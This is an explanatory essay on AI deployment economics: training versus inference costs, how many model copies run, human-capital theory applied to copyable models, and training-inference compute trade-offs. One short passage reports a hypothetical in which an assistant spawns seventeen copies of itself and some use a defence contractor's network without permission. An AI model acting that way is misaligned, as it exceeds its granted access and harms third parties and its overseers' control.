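# How training and inference costs shape the number of AI copies deployed

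## Training a model once and running it many times

An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers. A developer produces the file once and can then run it on as many suitable machines as it can pay for. Each running session is a copy of the model. The number of copies matters to economists because each one does work that a person might otherwise do. It matters to AI safety researchers because someone has to check what the copies do, and because copies of one model share its faults. Cost largely determines the number of copies. Making the model is very expensive, duplicating the file costs almost nothing, and each running copy adds a steady hourly cost.

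### What training produces and what running consumes

Most leading models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. In training, an algorithm runs examples through the network, measures the error in its output and adjusts the connection strengths, called weights, to reduce that error. It repeats this a huge number of times, and the resulting weights are what the developer has paid for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence published by the British government, describes two main stages of training. Pre-training exposes the network to billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Post-training then refines the model for use, with less computing and much more human labour.

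Running a finished model is called inference. A language model produces its answer one token (a short piece of text) at a time, with a fresh pass through the network for each. A copy reads the model's weights without changing them, but it builds up a working memory of its own conversation, called the KV cache. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that the network stores pairs of vectors for every token. Each pair has a key, which acts as an index, and a value, which holds the content. Later tokens use the keys to retrieve the values they need. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the 101st token of a conversation draws on 64,000 of these links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. The cache grows with the conversation, so a long session takes more memory than a short one with the same model.

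Running a large model therefore takes chips to do the arithmetic, fast memory for both the weights and the caches, and electricity. For example, Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI made public in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the weights plus some related numbers), of which 104 billion take part in processing any one token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). A router inside the network picks a few specialised sub-networks for each token, but the idle ones must stay in memory too. A post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Serve Kimi-K3 on your own GPUs*, puts the weights at about 1.4 terabytes. That just fits on one top-end machine with eight GPUs but leaves no room for the cache of a very long conversation, so in practice K3 needs several such machines.

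Once the weights are loaded, many conversations can share them. The chipmaker NVIDIA tested Qwen3.8-Max, an Alibaba model with 2.4 trillion parameters and 95 billion active per token, on a rack of 72 GPUs. It reported more than 4,000 tokens a second per GPU and more than 350 tokens a second per user. Dividing the rack's total speed by the speed per user gives about 800 simultaneous users. The real number is probably lower, since NVIDIA does not say that the rack reached both speeds together, and raising one usually lowers the other. The cost of adding copies is still uneven, because the first needs enough hardware to hold the whole model, while the next few hundred may need only their own share of memory and computing time.

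### Models, copies and agents

In ordinary speech, "an AI" can mean several things, so counting AIs requires choosing a unit. Beckmann and Butlin, following the philosopher David Chalmers, distinguish four candidates. The model is the abstract function that the weights define. A physical instance is a piece of hardware running the model. A virtual instance is the model running in a single conversation, whatever hardware does the computing. A thread is a conversation that continues even if the service switches to a different model partway through.

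A copy, or instance, is one running session with its own working memory. Hardware is a poor unit for counting copies because one step of a conversation may run in New York, the next in Texas and the third in California, while a single GPU serves many conversations in parallel. Beckmann and Butlin ask which of these things could be a mind, but their reasons for preferring the virtual instance to the hardware also apply to counting copies.

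That definition counts only copies that are running. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, puts ChatGPT's traffic in September 2025 at around 4 billion messages a day. Those messages were spread through the day, and the model does no computation for a conversation while waiting for the user to type, so the number of copies running at any given moment was far smaller.

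An agent is a copy that pursues a task over many steps and can use tools. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists a product as an agent only if it works with little supervision, pursues a high-level goal by breaking it into parts, changes things in its environment through tools, and copes with loosely specified instructions. Thirty products qualified, but nearly all of them relied on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini).

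It is harder to say how many agents a group of copies amounts to. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an assistant that spawns seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and some of the AI systems involved end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. They argue that the law should treat copies that pursue the same goals as a unit, rather than counting the assistant and its copies as eighteen agents. For computing costs, the count is eighteen, because each session needs its own memory and computation. Copying the weights does not copy a session, so a new copy starts without anything the first one has read unless someone passes the text along.

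### Three costs, of which one is nearly zero

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that making a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites modelling in which the hardware and energy cost of the final training run has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020, and single runs pass $1 billion by 2027. The final run is a small part of the total cost, because developers also pay for experiments and failed runs. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) puts spending on research computing in 2025 at $8.3 billion for OpenAI and $4.1 billion for Anthropic. In each case that was more than ten times the estimated cost of the final runs behind the models the company released that year. Most of those final-run estimates are shaky, but the gap is large enough to allow for substantial error.

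Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary two-terabyte drive, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) allows people to use them for free. Most leading American developers keep their weights secret, which makes them expensive or impossible for outsiders to get, but the developers themselves can still copy them for the price of storage and a network connection.

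Running each copy has ongoing costs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that an older NVIDIA chip, the A800, costs about $0.79 an hour, with a plausible range of $0.51 to $0.99, counting the chip's loss of value, electricity and maintenance. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), which proposes a way to spread inference across many owners' machines, adds the costs of networking, operations, security, coordination and failure. It then divides the total by the number of requests that finish correctly and on time, so a machine that is cheap to run can be expensive per successful request if it often fails.

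Training a model is a fixed cost, which stays the same however much a firm produces, while running each copy is a marginal cost, which each further unit adds. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* illustrates the difference with a factory that cost $1,000 and makes widgets for $10 each. The firm will keep making widgets at any price above $10, even if it never earns back the $1,000, because that money is a sunk cost, which no later decision can recover. But it might not build a second factory if it doesn't expect to earn back the cost. Similarly, once a developer has trained a model, the training cost gives it no reason to run more or fewer copies, though the prospect of earning that cost back strongly affects whether anyone trains the next model.

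Software is a familiar example of a product with a high fixed cost and almost no marginal cost. It is also a nonrival good, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Model weights are nonrival too, so a million copies can use them at once without wearing them out. But the chips that run the copies are rival, because computing capacity used by one copy is unavailable to the others. Ordinary software also needs computers, but it uses so little computing per user that a firm can often ignore it, whereas a large AI model uses too much to ignore.

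Suppose a model costs $500 million to make and each copy costs $1 an hour to run. With 10,000 copies running around the clock for a year, the cost of making the model comes to about $5.70 for each hour a copy runs, bringing the total to $6.70. With a million copies, the cost of making it falls to about six cents an hour, and the total to $1.06. Beyond that point, adding copies saves little, and only a lower running cost can reduce the total much. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) uses this cost structure to model when a firm should give a task to an AI system instead of an employee. The paper takes the number of deployments as given, so it does not explain what determines that number.

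Analysts disagree about whether "marginal cost" is the right name for the cost of running a model. Doug O'Laughlin argued in January 2025 that AI had brought marginal costs back to an industry used to operating without them. Stratechery counters that electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI chip, so the chip's owner will keep it busy regardless, and the real cost of one use is the other use it displaces, which economists call its opportunity cost. Its example is Microsoft, whose finance chief said that growth at its cloud business, Azure, would have topped 40 per cent if Azure had received all the GPUs that came online over two quarters. Microsoft gave many of them to its own products and researchers instead.

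The two views have much the same implications for the number of copies. Over a few months the stock of chips is more or less fixed, so running an extra copy of one model displaces other work. Over a few years a company can buy more chips, and their price becomes part of the cost of running more copies. Mixing the two views in one comparison causes problems, however. *DICOMPUTE* makes this point about equipment that a university already owns: an analyst may treat the purchase as sunk or charge for the other work the machines could be doing, but should not do both.

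A human worker also has a running cost, in wages, but a worker's training can't be copied to someone else. A surgeon's years of study produce one surgeon, and a hospital that wants a second needs someone else to train for just as long. Epoch AI infers that a developer can justify spending far more on training one model than anyone could spend on training one person. By its figures, training a frontier model commonly takes tens of thousands of GPUs, while running an instance takes only a few dozen. "Instance" here is best read as one working installation of the model, which can serve many sessions at once, as the NVIDIA measurements suggest.

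### What sets the number of copies

The number of copies running at once follows from a simple division:

copies running at once = compute set aside for inference ÷ compute used by one running copy

Both quantities in the division must be in the same unit, such as arithmetic operations per second, chips or dollars per hour. The division is true by definition, so it explains nothing without an account of what changes each quantity.

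The top of the fraction depends on how many chips a company has, how it divides them, and how much useful work they do while running. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's stock in late 2025 at the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s (a standard NVIDIA chip), with a range of 800,000 to 1.4 million. It estimated that about 44 per cent of this, or some 480,000 chips, went to inference and the rest to training and experiments. It also assumed that inference uses only 5 to 30 per cent of a chip's theoretical capacity, so better software could add many copies without new chips. Adding hardware is slower and more expensive. *Sovereign by necessity?* puts the capital cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at nearly $40 billion.

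The denominator, the computing power one copy uses, depends on the model and its task. A common rule of thumb, which Epoch AI uses, is two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. For Qwen3.8-Max, that makes 190 billion operations per token, or about 67 trillion operations per second for one copy producing 350 tokens per second. If every parameter were used for every token, the figure would be about 25 times higher. A copy working at a tenth of the speed would use a tenth as much computing power, so a count of copies means little without a stated speed. Harder problems need more tokens. Long conversations need more memory, and the speed at which chips can move data may then limit the number of copies before their capacity for arithmetic does. In that case, memory is the resource to use in the fraction.

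Training cost can affect the number of copies only by changing the total computing available or the computing each copy needs, and it could raise or lower the number. Training and inference compete for the same chips, so a big training run can leave fewer for copies while it lasts. A better model may attract customers whose payments buy more chips. According to *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), a larger model usually costs more both to train and to run. The same hardware can therefore run fewer copies of it. But a developer can sometimes train a small model for longer and get the same quality with less computing per copy.

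## What training is worth when the trained worker can be copied

How much a developer should spend on training depends on how much work the trained model will do. Economists have long studied the same problem in people. They call skill human capital, an asset that someone acquires at a cost and recoups through later output. Copying a trained model greatly changes this calculation, because training one model can improve the work of thousands or millions of copies at once.

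### Skill as an investment

Becker (1964), in *Investment in Human Capital*, applied the theory of investment to schooling, on-the-job training and health. The cost of training, in his account, includes teaching and equipment, but also whatever the trainee could have produced in the same hours. An investor weighs that cost against the extra earnings that follow, counting later earnings for less because money in hand could earn interest. If a skill costs C and adds k a year for n years, its rate of return is the r that solves

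C = (k ÷ r) × [1 − (1 + r)^−n]

A skill that costs $100,000 and adds $10,000 a year returns about 9.8 per cent a year if used for forty years and about 5.6 per cent if used for fifteen. If it becomes obsolete after ten years, it only recovers its cost. Becker gave the example of a working elephant, whose training took ten years and nearly $5,000. According to the book where he found the example, this was reasonable because elephants usually live for more than sixty years. He argued that young people do most of the studying because they have longer to collect the return, and that a bigger market leads people to invest more in skills because it lets them spend more of their working lives on one activity.

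Ben-Porath (1967), in *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings*, turned this into a plan for a whole life. A person divides each year between earning and learning, while existing skill wears away at a constant rate d. With L years of work left and an interest rate of r, a unit of skill that earns $1 a year is worth

[1 − e^−(r + d)L] ÷ (r + d)

If interest and depreciation are both 5 per cent a year, that comes to $9.82 with forty years left, $6.32 with ten and 95 cents with one, so people train less as retirement approaches. Interest and depreciation enter the formula only as a sum, so a skill that fades faster deters training exactly as a higher interest rate would. Ben-Porath also assumed that learning faster costs more per unit of skill, so the people in his theory spread their training over time. They begin with full-time study and then combine work with a shrinking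 amount of training.

These formulas count the years a skill is used, but the hours of use each year matter too. Rosen (1983), in *Specialization and Human Capital*, argued that because learning a skill costs the same however much it is later used, the return rises with every hour of use, and even people with identical talents gain by specialising. Suppose a business needs 2,000 hours a year of accounting and 2,000 of translation, and learning either skill costs $50,000. Training two employees in both skills costs $200,000, while training each in a different one costs $100,000 and provides the same hours of work. Once a specialist works full-time, the return can't be raised further this way, because one person has only so many working hours in a year.

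### Adding copies to the calculation

Becker, Ben-Porath and Rosen were all writing about people. Their reasoning extends to AI with one change, which is to multiply the hours of use by the number of copies. Let T be the amount spent on training and v(T) the value of one copy's output per hour after that training. If N copies each work h hours a year, the present value of all their work is

N × h × v(T) ÷ (r + d)

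The bottom of the fraction is Ben-Porath's, without a retirement date. Now add one more dollar of training. It raises the value of each hour's work by a small amount, written v′(T), and it does so for every hour of every copy. Further training is worthwhile until the last dollar brings back exactly a dollar:

N × h × v′(T) ÷ (r + d) = 1

For a human worker, N is 1. Suppose an extra dollar of training would add a thousandth of a cent to the value of each hour worked. A person who works 2,000 hours a year would gain two cents a year, which is worth 20 cents today if r + d is 10 per cent. That is less than the dollar spent. With ten copies of the worker, the same training would be worth $2.

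To find the best amount of training, one has to know how quickly its benefits tail off. Suppose that v grows as T to the power 0.25, so that doubling the spending raises the value of an hour's work by about 19 per cent. Writing v as A × T^0.25, where A is a constant, and solving the condition above gives

T = [0.25 × A × N × h ÷ (r + d)]^(4/3)

Ten times as many copies therefore justify about 21.5 times as much training (10^(4/3)). The table starts from a person for whom $200,000 of training is the right amount and whose work is then worth $40 an hour. It keeps hours at 2,000 a year and r + d at 10 per cent.

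| Copies | Best training spend | Value of an hour's work | Training spend per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | $40 | $200,000 |
| 10 | $4.3 million | $86 | $431,000 |
| 100 | $93 million | $186 | $928,000 |
| 1,000 | $2 billion | $400 | $2 million |

The last column shows that training spending per copy rises with the number of copies, because the developer responds to a larger number by training more. If the training bill were fixed, spending per copy would fall. Training spending is a quarter of the present value of the output at every size, because the exponent is 0.25.

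Longer hours have the same effect as more copies. A copy that runs around the clock works 8,760 hours a year, about 4.4 times as many as the person in the table, which alone would justify roughly seven times the training. Faster depreciation makes less training worthwhile. If r + d were 100 per cent a year instead of 10, it would take ten copies to justify the training that one person receives. An AI model that loses its value quickly can still be worth training heavily, but only if a great many copies run before it does.

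The power of 0.25 is an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. With a power of 0.1, ten times the copies justify about 13 times as much training, and with 0.5 they justify 100 times as much. The pattern can't continue indefinitely, because a million copies would justify $20 trillion of training, which is absurd. One reason it breaks down is that the benefits of training may tail off faster at very high spending. Another is that it relies on Ben-Porath's assumption that each person owns too little of the economy's total skill for their work to affect its price. That is reasonable for one accountant, but a developer that runs a million AI accountants will push down the price of accounting. The value of an hour then depends on N as well as T, and the justified training grows more slowly than in the table.

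Even so, I would expect the direction of the effect to survive any reasonable choice of numbers.

### Choosing how many copies to run

Once training is over, the developer faces a different choice. It has a model of a certain quality and must decide how many copies to run. Let B(N) be the total value of a year's work by N copies, and c the yearly cost of running one, including whatever else the chips could have earned. Running another copy is worthwhile as long as it adds more than it costs, so the developer should stop where

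B(N + 1) − B(N) = c

This gives a definite number of copies only if extra copies eventually become less valuable or a chip shortage pushes c up. Otherwise, if one copy were worth running, any number of copies would be.

The training bill is now a sunk cost, so it does not appear in the condition. If a copy costs $8,000 a year to run, and the next copy would earn $9,000 and the one after it $7,500, the developer should add only the first of these, whether the model cost $10 million or $10 billion to train. Becker made the same argument about layoffs. Because "sunk costs are sunk", a firm facing a fall in demand has no reason to dismiss trained workers who still produce more than their wages, even if training them was unwise.

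The comparison no longer holds if demand falls further. Becker pointed out that a firm may keep trained workers who produce less than their wages if it expects the slump to pass. Workers it lets go may take their skills to other jobs. An AI developer doesn't have this problem, because it can switch off 100,000 copies, store the weights and start the copies again when demand recovers. The number of copies should therefore follow demand more closely than the number of trained employees does, unless the developer has already committed to paying for the chips.

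The results of training do affect the condition. Better training makes each copy's work more valuable. In the example, a 20 per cent improvement would raise the second copy's earnings from $7,500 to $9,000, making it worth running. Training can also make copies cheaper to run. If c fell from $8,000 to $7,000, the second copy would be worth running without any improvement in its work. Either change raises N, and a higher N makes further training more worthwhile, so a developer has to plan training and the number of copies together.

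### The break-even test

Before training begins, the bill is not yet sunk, and a developer can still decide against the whole project. Suppose that a model would cost $1 billion and that each copy would earn $5,000 a year more than it costs to run. The developer needs

$1 billion ÷ $5,000 = 200,000 copy-years

to get its money back. It could reach that total with 200,000 copies running for one year or 50,000 running for four. These are averages over all the copies. The last copy may earn almost nothing above its running cost, so it is the earlier ones, doing more valuable work, that pay for the training.

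Interest and depreciation make the test harder for a slow project. If the interest rate is r and the margin on each copy shrinks at the rate d, the developer must keep 200,000 × (r + d) copies running. That is 20,000 copies if r + d is 10 per cent a year, and 200,000 if it is 100 per cent. The result also depends on what the $1 billion includes, since experiments and failed runs can cost far more than the final run. If $1 billion covered only the final run and the total cost were ten times as much, the model would need two million copy-years.

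Suppose the developer goes ahead and finds only half the demand it expected. With 100,000 copy-years at $5,000 each, it recovers $500 million and loses the other $500 million. It should still run those copies, because shutting them down would raise the loss to $1 billion. But it will probably think harder about paying for a successor.

### Hanson's emulations and Karnofsky's Duplicator

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes the economics of copied workers in a world of brain emulations, or "ems", which are computer models of particular human brains. An employer can train one em for a job and then make as many copies as it needs, which spreads the cost of training over all of them. Hanson calls the copies of one original person a clan. He expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans, because an employer that can hire another copy of the best worker has little reason to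 hire a worse one.

Copying also drives down wages. Hanson estimates that almost all wages would fall to within about four times the cost of renting an em's hardware once there were scans of a thousand competing people and a thousand useful ways to adjust their minds. *Variations*, a later chapter of the book, predicts that typical wages will keep falling as computers get cheaper, since computing is the main cost of em labour. It also predicts that the number of ems will grow faster than their economy and that the largest clans will slowly gain a bigger share of jobs and capital.

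If any em can make a copy of itself that will work for slightly less, competition could push wages down to the cost of hardware and leave nothing to repay the clan's investment in training. Hanson's answer is a contract under which the clan pays for training and marketing, and each copy owes it a share of its wages and may not accept a job that pays too little to cover that share. Clans without such contracts go bankrupt, so the surviving clans have them. One objection is that an em facing deletion would rather break the contract than honour it, and a single defector could be enough to drive wages down because it can be copied too.

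An AI developer decides where its copies run and what customers pay, so it does not need to bargain with them. The competition Hanson worried about within clans comes instead from rival developers and anyone else who obtains the weights. Hanson also expected ems to arrive before other forms of AI had come halfway to human abilities. That order now looks wrong, but his argument about copying does not depend on it.

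Temporary copies do most of the labour in Hanson's world. An em copies itself for a task that might take an hour, and the copy ends or retires when the task is done. This cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but the clan loses whatever the copy might have learned. Hanson also says that employers want workers whose results vary little but trainees whose results vary a lot. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, an essay on the same kind of simulated person, describes how this could work: hundreds of copies try different ways of learning a skill, and only the most successful one is kept and copied. If trained workers' output varies with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, the best of a hundred will be about 25 per cent better than the average. A company that trained a hundred people to employ one would waste most of its money, but with copying, the whole workforce can be as good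 as the best trainee. The other ninety-nine attempts become part of the training bill, like the failed runs behind an AI model.

*The Duplicator*, by Karnofsky, examined how copying people would affect economic growth. He borrowed a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that instantly copies anyone who walks into it, and assumed that each copy costs something to make. He argued that much of today's economy works around the limited time of people who are hard to replace. Copies of the biologist Jennifer Doudna could pursue every experiment the original has no time for, and copies of the head of Google could work at every level of the company.

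Karnofsky's larger claim is that a Duplicator would restore a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and higher output can support more people. He argues that this loop broke when richer families began having fewer children. In his example, 100 people produce 100 units of goods, every 10 units pay for one new copy, and new ideas raise productivity by 5 per cent, so the next year 110 people produce 115.5 units. He suggests that an economy with a Duplicator could double every year or even every month until it ran into physical limits.

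Cheap copies alone are not enough for that conclusion to hold. Karnofsky notes that new ideas may get harder to find, in which case the population must grow faster than the difficulty does. He also acknowledges debate about whether the historical record fits his account. Each AI copy needs chips as well as money, and factories can't produce chips instantly. Karnofsky's argument still usefully extends the investment formula, which treats the number of copies as given. In his account, copies help pay for more copies, and their ideas make all of them more productive.

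### Why a few models have most of the copies

Ten million copies could all come from one model or from a thousand different ones. Fixed costs favour fewer models, since the producer with the most copies has the lowest average cost. Korinek and Ng (2017) point out that an innovator who can keep others from using a digital innovation also gains power over prices.

The investment formula adds a second reason. If a developer divides its copies equally between two separately trained models, each model has half as many copies to justify its training. With the power of 0.25 used above, the best amount to spend on training each one falls by a factor of 2.5, and the value of an hour's work falls by about 21 per cent. On these assumptions, two specialised models would be the better choice only if each did work worth at least about 19 per cent more than a general model's for the same training spend.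 In practice, a developer can avoid much of this loss by training one large model and adapting it cheaply to different uses.

Customers' preferences have the same effect. In *The Economics of Superstars*, Rosen asked why a few performers earn so much more than others who are nearly as good. One reason he gave is that a larger amount of mediocre work is a poor substitute for good work. If one surgeon saved 10 per cent more lives than others, most patients would pay more than 10 per cent extra for that surgeon. The other reason, as McLaughlin (2020) explains in *Sherwin Rosen*, is that technology lets many people enjoy the same performance at once, so the best performers can serve huge audiences and take most of the earnings. A surgeon can't serve that many people, but a model that was slightly better at surgery could, if there were enough machines to run it.

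The size of the market limits how many models can recover their training costs. If customers would buy two million copy-years at a margin of $5,000 each, the total margin is $10 billion, which can pay for at most ten models that cost $1 billion each to train. Competition between the ten would probably reduce the margin, and then fewer could recover their costs. This is consistent with today's agent products relying heavily on three families of models. One model will not necessarily take over, though, because companies may pay to train their own to avoid depending on a competitor, and small models may do simple tasks more cheaply than large ones.

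### Who pays for general skills

An employer that pays to train a worker risks losing them. Becker showed that this risk depends on the kind of skill. General training is equally useful at other firms. A machinist trained in the army, for example, can use the same skills at an aircraft manufacturer. Specific training, such as learning how a firm is organised, is useful only to the firm that provides it.

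In a competitive labour market, general training raises the wage a worker could get elsewhere by as much as it raises the worker's output. The employer must then pay the higher wage or lose the worker, so it gets no return on the training. Becker concluded that trainees pay for general training themselves by accepting lower wages while they learn. A trainee who could produce $50,000 worth of goods in a year, and whose training costs $15,000, would earn $35,000 that year. The American military, by contrast, paid for much of its recruits' general training without matching civilian wages afterwards. Becker reported that well over 90 per cent of the country's commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces.

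Specific training does not raise the wage a worker could earn elsewhere, so the employer can earn a return on it. But the employer loses its investment if the worker leaves, and a worker who has paid for the training loses theirs if the firm dismisses them. Becker expected the two to share both the cost and the return, with the firm paying more than the worker could earn elsewhere to discourage resignations.

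An AI model can't leave for a higher wage elsewhere, so a developer that keeps the weights can collect the return on general skills as well as specific ones. General skills may even be the better investment, because a model that can do many jobs can be deployed in more copies, which spreads the training cost further. The developer also avoids a difficulty that Becker saw in financing human skills, which is that people can't sell their human capital or easily borrow against it. A company can sell or license a model's weights, and investors can own shares in the company.

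A developer's customers still face the old problem. If a hospital pays to improve a model's general medical knowledge, the developer can sell the improved model to every other hospital. Becker's reasoning suggests that the hospital would rather pay to adapt the model to its own records and procedures, which is worth little to anyone else. But the hospital could lose that investment if the developer withdrew the model, much as a laid-off worker loses the value of training specific to the old job.

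### Imitation and open weights

Becker observed that a firm needs a patent or secrecy to stop competitors from using a new process it develops, but a skill needs no such protection because nobody can use it without the permission of the person who has it. AI models resemble inventions more than workers in this respect. Someone who obtains a copy of the weights can use everything the model learned without asking the developer, and the developer's own copy still works as well as before. Rivals can also imitate a model without its weights, for example by training another model on its answers.

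Imitation need not make the model any less useful, but it reduces what the developer can charge. If competition wears away the developer's margin at a rate of m a year, its return on training becomes

N × h × v(T) ÷ (r + d + m)

where v(T) now stands for the part of each hour's value that the developer can collect. Suppose that r + d is 50 per cent a year and that imitation adds another 50. The return halves, and with the power of 0.25 the developer can justify only about 40 per cent of the training it would otherwise have paid for.

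Publishing the weights goes further, because anyone with suitable machines can immediately offer the same model. A company that hosts Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, for example, pays for chips and electricity but not for training, so competition between hosts should push the price towards the cost of running the model. Customers then buy more copies because the price is lower. Moonshot AI earns less from each copy and needs another source of income to recover the cost of training. Open weights can therefore increase the number of copies of an existing model while making its successor harder to fund.

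## Trading training compute against inference compute

A developer can use extra training to improve a model's work, or to get the same work with less compute per task. It can also train the model less and let it compute for longer on each task. This training-inference trade-off changes how much compute each running copy uses, so it can multiply or divide the number of copies on the same chips without changing the quality of their work.

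### Training more to run for less

Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running it takes about two. A model with N parameters trained on D tokens of text therefore needs about 6ND operations for training and 2N for each token it processes afterwards. Training on more text increases the training compute without changing the compute per token needed to run the model.

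In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model for a fixed training budget has about 20 training tokens (D) per parameter (N). Researchers call this ratio Chinchilla-optimal, after the model Hoffmann's team trained. The calculation leaves out the cost of running the model. A developer that expects heavy use may train a smaller model on far more text, which researchers call overtraining. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter.

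*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the amount of use at which overtraining pays off. If a small model (S) and a large one (L) perform equally well, the small one is cheaper overall once the developer needs more than

Q = 6(N_S × D_S − N_L × D_L) ÷ 2(N_L − N_S)

tokens of output. The top of the fraction is the extra cost of training the small model, and the bottom is the saving on each token. Suppose that a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens performs as well as one with 35 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens. The smaller model takes about 1.7 × 10^23 more operations to train but saves 70 billion on every token, so it breaks even after 2.4 trillion tokens. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once put the company's output at about 100 billion tokens a day, according to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*.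 At that rate the smaller model would break even in 24 days. It would also halve the arithmetic per token, so the same chips could run about twice as many copies from the first day.

A developer can't shrink a model indefinitely. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites an estimate by de Vries that the smallest workable model is about 30 per cent of the Chinchilla-optimal size, which would allow at most 3.3 times as many copies. Huang and colleagues found that very small models never learn rare, complex tasks, however much text they train on, because common tasks use up their capacity. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) calculates from the Chinchilla results that size and training data are complements, so even above the minimum size, each further cut takes a disproportionate amount of extra data to make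 up for it.

A developer can make a smaller model by pruning, which removes weights that contribute little, or by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Distillation requires training the larger model first and paying for its outputs, but each copy of the small model is then cheaper to run. The small model may be worse in ways that tests miss. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so two models with the same score may not be equally useful.

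### Computing for longer on each task

A cheaper model can sometimes match a better one by trying a problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time has about a 75 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 27 attempts. The gain on a whole benchmark is usually smaller, because some problems are harder for the model than others. If the model solves half the problems 10 per cent of the time and the other half never, its average is still 5 per cent, but with 27 attempts at each problem it solves only about 47 per cent of them.

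The extra attempts are useful only if someone can pick out the right one. Automatic tests can often check a computer program with little effort, while judging an essay takes more work. Emadi (2026) warns in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* that many studies count a question as solved if any of, say, 100 answers is correct, although a user receives only one. Some studies also use the benchmark's answer key to choose the answer, or leave out the cost of training the system that chooses it.

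Overtraining and repeated sampling work well together. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared small models with equal training budgets and equal inference budgets, so smaller models got more attempts. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, an overtrained model with 37 million parameters scored 49.9 per cent with about 27 attempts. The best Chinchilla-optimal model, with 455 million parameters, scored 27.3 per cent with two. Overtrained models also scored higher on the other seven tests, and their advantage remained after further training on three of them. But the scoring counts an answer as correct if any attempt is correct, which is the problem Emadi describes, and every model had fewer than a billion parameters. The study is better evidence for training smaller models when many attempts are planned than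 for how much users of a large model would gain.

Reasoning models, which became prominent with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, write out intermediate steps before answering. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) found that they wrote 7 to 15 times as much text as ordinary models of the same size. On open-ended questions, their accuracy approached or matched the best available for the same inference compute. On multiple-choice questions, their accuracy was well below that, so a larger model that answered directly was usually a better use of the same compute.

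### How much of one replaces the other

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) collected exchange rates between training and inference compute for several of these techniques, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The table gives the largest exchange they found for each. The last column follows from the change in inference compute, assuming the number of chips stays the same.

| Technique | Training compute | Inference compute | Tasks the same chips can handle at once |
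|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 1.2 orders more | 0.7 orders less | 5 times as many |
| Pruning | about 1 order more | about 1 order less | 10 times as many |
| Tree search in games | 1.6 orders less | 1.6 orders more | one fortieth as many |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 3 orders less | 6 orders more | one millionth as many |
| Repeated sampling, expensive checking | 1 order less | 1.45 orders more | one twenty-eighth as many |

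"Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference", a report by Epoch AI, gives the rule of thumb that each technique saves about one order of magnitude of training or inference compute in exchange for somewhat more than one order of magnitude of the other. It has no figure for step-by-step reasoning, which has since become the main way to use more compute on each answer.

For a newer estimate, Ruiloba Portilla grouped published models by training compute. Models trained with about 10^25 operations needed about 111,300 inference tokens to score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, while models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the two counts differ by a factor of about 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

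The difference in compute is probably smaller still, because a model with less training usually has fewer parameters and needs less compute per token. If both groups had the same ratio of training tokens to parameters, the weaker models would be about a third of the size, and 14 times the tokens would take only about 4.5 times the compute. The comparison also mixes models from different developers and dates, so they differ in more than training compute.

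A cleaner comparison is between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train. It gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller one on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, a test of agents that use tools. A developer therefore can't assume the same trade-off between training and inference compute for every task its copies do.

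For some tasks, better models may not use fewer tokens. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Eliassi-Rad, 2026) tested a family of models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on arithmetic and algorithmic problems. The larger models solved harder problems, but there was no consistent sign that they needed fewer tokens for a correct answer. Since each of their tokens costs more, the larger models in this family are an expensive way to solve problems that a smaller one can handle. However, all the models were distilled from the same model, which may be why their answers are similar in length.

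### The cheapest way to divide compute

Given an exchange rate, a developer can work out the cheapest mixture of training and inference. Erdil did this for Epoch AI. Let T be the compute spent on training and I the compute spent on running the model over its whole life. Suppose that b orders of magnitude more training can replace a orders of magnitude of inference. If the developer moves a distance s in that direction, performance stays the same and total compute becomes

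T × 10^(bs) + I × 10^(−as)

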